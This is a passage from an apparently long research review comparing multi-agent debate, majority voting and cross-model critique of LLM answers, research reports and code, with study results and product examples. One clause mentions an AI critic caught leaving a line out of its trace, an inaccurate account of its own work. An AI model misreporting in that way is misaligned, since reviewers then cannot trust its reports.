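The final vote can still get slightly worse, because copies that have read the same answers are more likely to be wrong together. With the weights above, a vote of the five copies is right 68.3 percent of the time before the exchange and 67.5 percent after one round.

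Choi and colleagues support the theory with accuracy curves that stay nearly flat from round to round, but some of their figures fit it badly. On formal logic, the average accuracy of Qwen's copies fell from 49.4 percent in the first round to 40.5 in the fifth. On arithmetic, it was 54.0 percent in the first round of debate, although a single answer without debate was right 81.4 percent of the time. The first exchange seems to have done real damage there, which a martingale does not predict. (Choi and colleagues capped replies at 512 tokens, so some debate answers may simply have run out of room.)

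### What a good objection would change

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the copies a model reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the model itself, which is true when identical copies all read each other. The second is that models count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one.

A more capable critic breaks the assumption of equal peers, but its benefit is limited if the models only count answers. Suppose that the answerer starts with weights of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, the critic starts with 8 and 2, and each reads both answers. The answerer's expected chance of being right rises from 60 to 61.7 percent, but the critic's falls from 80 to 78.3, so their average stays at 70. Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for different models that all read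 each other and start with equal total weights. An answerer that only counts answers can rise towards its critic's level but never past it, so the user would do better to take the critic's original answer.

The assumption that models only count votes fails when a critic supports its objection with evidence. Suppose four copies of a model approve the program that returns 0 for the list −3, −8, and one critic names that list. Counting gives the critic one vote in five, but running the program on that list settles the question regardless of the vote. True objections therefore move the answerer further than false ones.

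To see how much such a bias could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze any copy's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose from 70.8 percent to 82.9, above the vote's 76.9. This method can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key, and part of the gain comes from giving each copy several chances to hit the right answer. Two usable versions steered copies towards the previous round's majority, for example by letting a copy keep its answer if it matched the majority's. With two rounds, these raised the average from 73.3 to about 76 percent, still slightly below a plain vote.

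Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three situations in which an exchange can be worth the computation: the participants have different information, an outside check accepts good changes and rejects bad ones, or different models make less correlated errors. Even then, the models have to make use of these advantages. In one test, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to choose among four candidates. All saw the same four facts, which favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate in 18.2 percent of cases, compared with 7.7 percent for a vote of the five copies without discussion and 1.0 percent for a vote of 30 separate answers, which used nearly the same amount of computation as the debate.

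This is not a clear win for debate, because its score was still below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Debate also did worse than a version in which the copies read messages about unrelated problems (24.8 percent). All five copies mentioned all their private facts in only 6 percent of cases. One copy that saw every fact was right 92.5 percent of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

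### Twenty-three models and nine samples

Choi and colleagues relied mostly on two small, old models. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* with 23 open-weight models from 11 developers, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model, which produces nine replies, with a vote over nine separate answers from the same model. Each benchmark had 100 questions. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

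| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Most models already got nearly all the arithmetic right, so debate had little to improve there. On the other three tasks, debate scored 3.3, 6.6 and 5.7 points higher than a single answer. But it did no better than a vote over nine samples, and on common sense the vote was significantly better.

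The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the copies kept rereading each other's replies. Debate also took 1.6 times as long. The vote therefore did as well as debate with less than a third of the total tokens. If the comparison had matched total tokens, the vote would, if anything, have had more samples.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared the methods by tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B on 250 harder exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies of the model debating for three rounds were right 56.7 percent of the time and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples was right 58.1 percent of the time and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be chance. The methods differed more in how often they produced unanimous wrong answers, which happened on 16.4 percent of questions after debate, compared with 2.4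 percent for five separate answers.

Small technical faults can create or hide a difference of this size. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, debate scored 1.84 points below the matched vote. Some models had written so much that the transcript left no room for a final answer, and the scoring program counted the missing answers as wrong. After a rerun with more space, the gap was 0.06 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, debate had first led by 3.2 points because a limit on thinking tokens cut off some of the separate answers mid-argument, while debating copies could finish by using what their peers had written. With the limit corrected, debate was 0.6 points behind.

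### Mixing the models

All of those comparisons used copies of one model, so we learn little from them about a critic that makes different mistakes. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue that debate has lacked a mix of different models. They also criticise researchers for often testing new debate methods against nothing stronger than one direct answer from one model.

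Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models. One, AgentVerse, decides what kinds of expert the question needs, then has one solver debate with three critics. The debate methods beat a single answer with step-by-step reasoning in less than 20 percent of comparisons, and self-consistency did better than debate with a similar amount of computation. Debate improved when they used different models in the same debate.

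However, a vote among different models also beats a vote among copies of one, because different models share fewer errors. A debate between different models should therefore be compared with a vote among the same models. Ferreira and colleagues did this with 80 teams of three different models. Debate averaged 88.4 percent, and a vote over nine separate answers, three from each model, averaged 89.4. The difference was 1.04 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61), and it was nearly the same on a second set of questions. When the votes of more accurate models counted for more, the difference grew to 1.35 points.

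Mixed teams were nonetheless better at correcting themselves. When the majority was wrong in the first round, mixed teams overturned it 63.7 percent of the time, and teams of identical copies 42.9 percent. This is some of the best evidence that a different model contributes something to a discussion. Part of the difference, however, may arise because a mixed team can contain one strong model that two weak ones have outvoted, whereas if two copies of the same model miss a question, the third is less likely to know the answer.

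An exchange that overturns many wrong majorities also may still do no better than the vote, because nine answers may produce fewer wrong majorities. In a smaller test with ten mixed teams, accuracy was 84.6 percent after the first answers and 87.2 percent after one exchange. It then stayed between 87.0 and 87.5 percent through the fifth round, so nearly all the benefit came from reading the others' answers once. The comparison behind that 2.6-point gain is not compute-matched, because the exchange doubled the number of replies from three to six.

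Debate did better than the vote for some teams. Teams of three strong models gained 0.44 points, and four-model teams that included their weakest member twice gained 2.8 points on exam questions. Both differences were statistically significant, but Ferreira and colleagues made many comparisons, so a few would probably look significant by chance. They recommend mixing models and skipping the debate. They tested mostly small models that could read each other's answers but had no tools to check them, so this advice may not apply to a strong critic that can run a program.

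### Budgets at which an exchange did better

Multi-agent methods often lose their advantage when the baseline is stronger than a single answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine studies, including those of Choi, Zhang and their colleagues. Multi-agent methods beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a baseline of repeated samples from one model, but in 53 of those they did not beat the repeated samples. However, six of the nine studies set out as sceptical audits, so they are not a fair sample of the literature.

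One of the nine, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It tested 34 configurations, mainly with Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. A single answer was right 64.3 percent of the time. With up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, the best results were 68.7 percent for self-consistency, 70.0 for debate and 71.4 for mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, a final copy of the model combines the other copies' answers. In this study, further layers of copies read and rewrote those answers first.

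Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving as it grew. An exchange may therefore be worth using once more samples no longer help. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend self-consistency when the available computation is less than about three times what a single answer needs.

Debate's lead of 1.3 points is small, since each score on a test of this size has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The comparison between methods is somewhat more precise than that because they all answered the same questions, but chance could still explain the lead. Debate and mixture-of-agents probably also had more chances at a lucky best score, because they had two settings to vary (the number of copies and the number of rounds or layers) and self-consistency had only one.

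The comparison also depends on how computation is measured. Wunderlich and colleagues matched the methods on estimated running time. A model takes in its whole input at once but writes one token at a time, so reading is much faster than writing. Most of debate's extra tokens are for reading, so matching on time favors debate more than matching on tokens would. Debate may therefore compare less well for someone who pays for every token. The result also depends on the model. On the same benchmark, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found mixture-of-agents with Llama-3.1-8B to be 7.2 points worse than self-consistency at equal tokens.

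Choosing a stronger model made a much bigger difference than any of these methods. Every configuration using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama scored below 53 percent, including some that used more computation than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 64.3 percent. Wunderlich and colleagues used older models that don't reason at length before answering, and leave open whether the results would hold for models that do.

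### Work that no vote can settle

Voting works only when separate answers can match. Nine biographies or nine reviews of a paper will all differ, so the simpler alternative to debate is a single draft or some way of pooling several. When Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, 54.6 percent of the checkable claims were correct in a single draft and 55.6 percent after debate. Across nine separate drafts pooled, 64.6 percent were correct, although part of that advantage comes from pooling, which reduces the effect of one bad draft.

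In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) asked researchers who had written 44 meta-analyses in economics to each rank three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. The researchers didn't know which system had written which report. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model, and the other two came from debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. They had registered the design of the test in advance.

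On average, authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above the report from one debate tool (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above the report from the other (0.16 to 0.95). The second tool used about thirty times as many tokens, so matching the budgets is unnecessary because the single pass won with fewer. However, all three reports had the same length and format, so a debate that found more problems had no extra room to list them. The rankings also reflect what authors found useful, which is not always what is correct.

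If Havranek and Irsova had used Gemini as the only judge, the expensive debate tool would have won and they would have concluded that it worked. Gemini was the only AI judge whose model family had written none of the reports. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while authors who remembered their real report usually ranked it first. This disagreement also weakens King and Worthington's case for AI reviews, which relied mainly on an AI judge.

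## How cross-model review is used in practice

Microsoft, OpenAI and GitHub released forms of cross-model review in 2026, mainly for research reports and code. Anthropic's engineers have handed most of their code review to AI, but they use only Claude, the company's own model.

| System | Answerer | Critic | Rounds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Researcher, Critique | GPT | Claude | One review pass | Nobody separately: the report goes out after Claude's pass |
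| Copilot Researcher, Model Council | GPT and Claude, separately | None | None | The user |
| Codex plugin, review on request | Claude | Codex | One per request | The user |
| Codex plugin, review gate | Claude | Codex | No stated limit | Codex, whose findings stop Claude from finishing |
| Claude Code team | Claude | Other Claude agents | Three | Claude agents vote on findings, and people approve riskier changes |

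### Research reports in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft's Researcher agent collects information from the web and a user's work files and writes a report. With Critique, OpenAI's GPT writes a draft, and Claude then revises it to improve its structure and completeness, favour reputable sources and tie the main statements to citations. GPT can't respond to the revisions, so if Claude introduces an error while editing, it goes straight to the user. Critique runs by default once an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*.

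Microsoft's Model Council sends the same question to GPT and Claude separately. The user receives both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what appears in only one. Neither model can cause the other to abandon a correct answer, but the user has to check the reports.

Microsoft's evidence for Critique comes from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The lead is 13.88 percent, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the lead is probably not due to chance.

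That lead is between two whole products, though, which differ in their search tools, prompts and writing models as well as in whether they have a reviewer. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) reported Microsoft's claim that the review approach had enabled Researcher's higher score than Perplexity's system. To support that claim, Microsoft would need to compare Researcher with and without Critique, and ideally also with a version in which GPT reviews its own draft, which would use about as much computation as Critique does.

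### Codex as a reviewer inside Claude Code

In *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, OpenAI presents a plugin that lets users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, call OpenAI's own assistant, Codex. They can request a standard review or an "adversarial" one, which questions the design and can focus on a specific risk such as data loss. According to OpenAI's *Codex plugin for Claude Code*, both reviews are read-only, so Codex can criticize the code but not change it.

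With an optional setting called the review gate, Codex reviews Claude's response whenever Claude is about to finish. If Codex finds issues, Claude has to address them before it can stop. OpenAI warns that this can start a long loop between the two models and quickly use up a subscriber's allowance, and advises users to turn it on only if they plan to watch the session. Because false objections prolong the loop as well as true ones, Codex can keep Claude from finishing even when it is wrong. The critic could not do this in most debate experiments, where the answerer could keep its answer and let the rounds run out.

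### Claude reviewing Claude

Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code itself. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe what happens to a change before it reaches users:

1. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second Claude agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Automated tests run on several platforms. A failure blocks the change.
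3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. Open findings from either review block the change.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.

After that, Anthropic's employees try the change before the public gets it, and engineers can quickly undo it.

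The vote in step 3 can only remove findings. It should reduce false alarms, much as Song's filter did by keeping only the errors that two of three separate reviews had reported. But it can't recover a bug that all the bug-finding agents missed, and agents built on the same model are likely to miss some of the same bugs.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. Those are good results for a process that spends less human time on each change, though at exactly double and 40 percent, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth. These figures don't isolate the effect of the reviewers, because the models writing the code may also have improved in those months.

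The review process has had trouble stopping. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and tells the author to rethink.

### One developer's 51 reviews

A developer who blogs as paddo objects that Anthropic's process has no second model. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) uses Codex, Grok or Gemini to review changes that Claude has already reviewed. Claude then checks each new finding against the code and discards those it considers false.

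The logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 597 reports by other models, and 51 of them could be matched to an earlier Claude review of the same change. In 45 of the 51, the other model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the findings were wrong. One of the real bugs, which Codex and Grok found independently, counted a refund twice after a payment timed out. Another let one user read another user's files.

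Those bugs are a concern for anyone who has relied on Claude alone. But many of the 51 reviews covered the same changes. The 29 reviews that found serious bugs reported 44 of them in only about ten changes, and 12 of those reviews were of one large change. Some of the bugs may not have existed when Claude did its review, since paddo committed new code between some of the reviews and suspects that fixes from one round introduced bugs found in the next. Claude also reviewed at medium effort. A small model extracted the counts, and paddo spot-checked them.

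Even a perfect log of this kind cannot be used to show that a different model was needed, because it doesn't record what another Claude review would have found. If a second Claude review would have found a serious bug in 25 of the 51 cases, most of the benefit came from reviewing a second time, but if it would have found one in only two cases, the case for another model is very strong. Song's experiment with planted errors did have that control.

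The log also relies on Claude to judge objections to code that Claude had passed. It counts a finding as a bug if Claude wrongly accepted it, and as a false alarm if Claude wrongly rejected it. A better test would freeze each change, give it to a fresh Claude session and to another model at similar effort, and confirm every reported bug by making the program fail.

paddo has other evidence that comes closer to a fair comparison. When several models repeatedly attempted the same past coding tasks, Opus failed the same two tests on one task in all four runs, and Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, which Sonnet never did in 80. Here the same model did get more chances, and they didn't help. These are a few picked examples of writing code, not reviewing it, and on one task no company's model succeeded.

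### A form that leaves no room for bare disagreement

The simplest way to keep a critic from only saying that an answer is wrong is to give it a form that requires more detail. Students at UT Austin learn one such form from the course slides *Models should verify each other*, in which Claude reviews code by Codex, or Codex reviews code by Claude. The reviewer receives the recorded change and can read the rest of the code but not edit it. It does not receive the diagnosis from the model that wrote the code, because that might lead it to the same mistake.

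Every finding has a number, a class, a severity, a location, a description of the problem and a required action. The class is a defect in the work, a wrong assumption in the task or a problem with the tools. The severity determines how the builder must respond. The builder must resolve a "blocker" before anyone accepts the work and answer an "improve" with a change, an investigation or evidence, but need only acknowledge a "nit".

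The example in the slides is a cache, a store of saved results, that serves several customers. Two customers may both have a user number 7. The old code filed results under the user number alone, so one customer's user could receive another customer's data.

| No. | Severity | Location | Problem | Required action | Builder's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocker | Cache code, lines 42–43 | Users with the same number share an entry | Add the customer to the key, and add a test | *Addressing*: makes both changes |
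| 2 | Improve | Cache tests, lines 18–27 | No test has two customers with the same user number | Add one | *Pushing back*: the test at line 18 already does this, and it fails on the old code |
| 3 | Nit | Documentation, lines 1–14 | The key format is unclear | Clarify it | *Acknowledged*: will clarify |

The builder must answer each numbered finding exactly once, under one of four headings. The fourth heading is "Investigating". A missing, repeated or invented number makes the whole response invalid, and a short program could check for that. The builder therefore can't skip an objection, but it can dispute one, as it does on finding 2 by pointing to a test that the reviewer can look up in the next round. If a blocker is still in dispute after the last round, the exact point of disagreement goes to a person.

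"This program is wrong" has no line number, failure or required action, so it would not get through. A false objection might. The critic that Elasky and colleagues caught leaving a line out of its trace could have filled in every field convincingly. The form helps in that case only because it tells the builder where to look and what to reproduce. (Qiu and Gill's rules, by contrast, have a separate verdict for doubts that an auditor cannot yet back up with code.)

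The slides include no experiment, but Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, tested a related idea. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of steps, each of which must have one justification: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate model judges then check whether that justification accounts for everything the step changed. For instance, a computation can justify changing 2x + 3 = 7 to x = 2, but not also adding an unstated condition that a later step needs.

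Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 machine-written proofs and had GPT-5.5 check them in this form and as ordinary text. It caught 90 of the errors with the form and 79 without. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where it caught 29 of 32 with the form and 20 without. It also caught all 20 made-up citations with the form, compared with 18 without. The form made no difference for arithmetic errors, circular reasoning or misapplied theorems. This makes sense for arithmetic, because writing out the justification for each step exposes a missing assumption, but a wrong sum is already visible in ordinary text. GPT-5.5 checked the proofs in the form step by step and the ordinary text in a single call, so extra computation may explain some of the gain. The study also applied the form only to the proofs, not to the critic's objections.

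### Checks first, opinions second

Tests can resolve many possible objections before a second model reads anything. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) describes a routine in which the agent that wrote the code first runs the automated tests and fixes what fails. Models from other families review the code only after that. A lead model checks their findings, reruns the tests on the final version and decides whether it is ready. Bronsdon settles the questions that need human judgement.

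In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends three kinds of test. An *end-to-end test* goes through a whole task as a user would, such as putting an item in a basket and paying for it. A *differential test* runs an old and a new version of a program on the same inputs and compares the outputs. In a *property test*, someone states a rule that should always hold, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it.

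A property test would have caught the error in the program that returns 0 for the list −3, −8. The test would run the program on random lists and check that the number it returns as the largest is in the list. One of those lists would soon contain only negative numbers, and the program would fail the check even if no critic had thought of that case. Once written, the test takes almost no effort to repeat.

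Osmani also reports that a separate grader with a rubric raised success at generating structured files by up to 10 points in Anthropic's internal testing. The rubric may have mattered more than the separate grader, since in *Seq@K*, critiques written with a rubric helped much more than those without one.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system of many models, codenamed MDASH, that checks suspected security bugs through both debate and tests. Some agents debate whether an attacker could reach and exploit each flaw. Where the type of bug allows, a later stage builds an input to trigger the flaw and runs it. Even if two debaters agree on a flaw, it remains only a suspicion until the program fails. Factual claims can be tested in a similar way by opening the cited source. A quick search would also have settled many of the objections in Song's experiment that claimed a tool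 did not exist.

### Calling the critic only when it is likely to help

If no test is available, a system can still use the critic only on answers that are more likely to be wrong, such as those with low stated confidence or those on which two models disagree. This reduces cost and can also make review useful where reviewing every answer would do harm.

Take again the answerer that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, with a critic that leads it to spoil 5 percent of its right answers and repair 25 percent of its wrong ones. Reviewing every answer lowers the total to 880. Suppose a warning sign picks out 200 answers, of which 120 are right and 80 wrong. Reviewing only those spoils 6 and repairs 20, so the total rises to 914 with a fifth of the reviews. The same critic now helps because only 60 percent of the answers it reviews are right, instead of 90 percent. Real gains would probably be smaller,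 because the flagged questions are likely to be harder for the critic too.

Selective review can miss wrong answers that carry no warning sign. A system that reviewed only low-confidence answers would not have reviewed the confident mistakes that debate corrected in *CRAwDAD*. Reviewing only when two models disagree also misses errors, because the models sometimes start with the same wrong answer. It saves less computation than filtering by confidence, since the second model has to answer every question to reveal any disagreement.

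GitHub's Copilot coding assistant has a critic review its work at particular stages. This critic, called Rubber Duck, runs on a different model from the main agent, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. The main agent can pass it a plan, code or tests. *Brainstorm with the Rubber Duck agent in GitHub Copilot CLI* (abhirockzz, 2026) lists three points when this happens: after the agent drafts a plan, after it finishes a complicated piece of code, and after it writes tests but before it runs them. Reviewing the plan is expected to help most, since a mistake there affects everything built on it. Reviewing tests before running them guards against badly written tests that pass on faulty code. Rubber Duck first used GPT to review Claude's work, and in May 2026 GitHub added Claude as a reviewer for GPT (GitHub, 2026).

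### Agreement as a filter

Several reviewers can also help without communicating, if a system releases only the answers they all accept. Saldivar and Slivinski tried this on 185 expert-level questions, most of them in mathematics. A model with web search answered 155 (83.8 percent) correctly. Theoria, their step-by-step method, certified 105 answers and declined the rest. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 each gave every answer a single confidence score, and the researchers accepted each model's 105 highest-rated answers.

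In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted answers that were right, and *coverage* is the share of questions that received an accepted answer.

| Accept an answer if | Accepted | Wrong among them | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods accept it | 67 | 2 | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| At least two accept it | 109 | 7 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| Any one accepts it | 140 | 15 | 89.3% | 75.7% |
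| No filter | 185 | 30 | 83.8% | 100% |

Used by itself, each of the three methods had a precision between 91.4 and 93.3 percent. Theoria's was the lowest, but the differences were far too small to matter. For filtering alone, a single confidence score did as well as Theoria's elaborate procedure.

The best rule depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Moving from "any one" to "all three" blocks 13 more wrong answers but withholds 60 more right ones. The change is worthwhile if releasing a wrong answer is at least five times as bad as withholding a right one, which may be true of a drug dose but probably not of a trivia question.

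Requiring agreement works here because the methods accepted partly different wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, any two methods would have both accepted about two of the 30 wrong answers. Theoria and Opus shared two, but GPT-5.5 shared four with each of them. All three methods accepted the same two wrong answers, so no rule based on their agreement could have caught those.

With only 67 accepted answers, a measured precision of 97.0 percent is compatible with a true precision of about 90 to 99 percent. Saldivar and Slivinski also computed the combinations from results they already had, and set the cut-off for the two confidence scores to match Theoria's 105. Someone using the filter on new questions would have to fix the cut-offs in advance. They would also need a plan for the other 118 questions, because the strictest rule held back about 90 correct answers.
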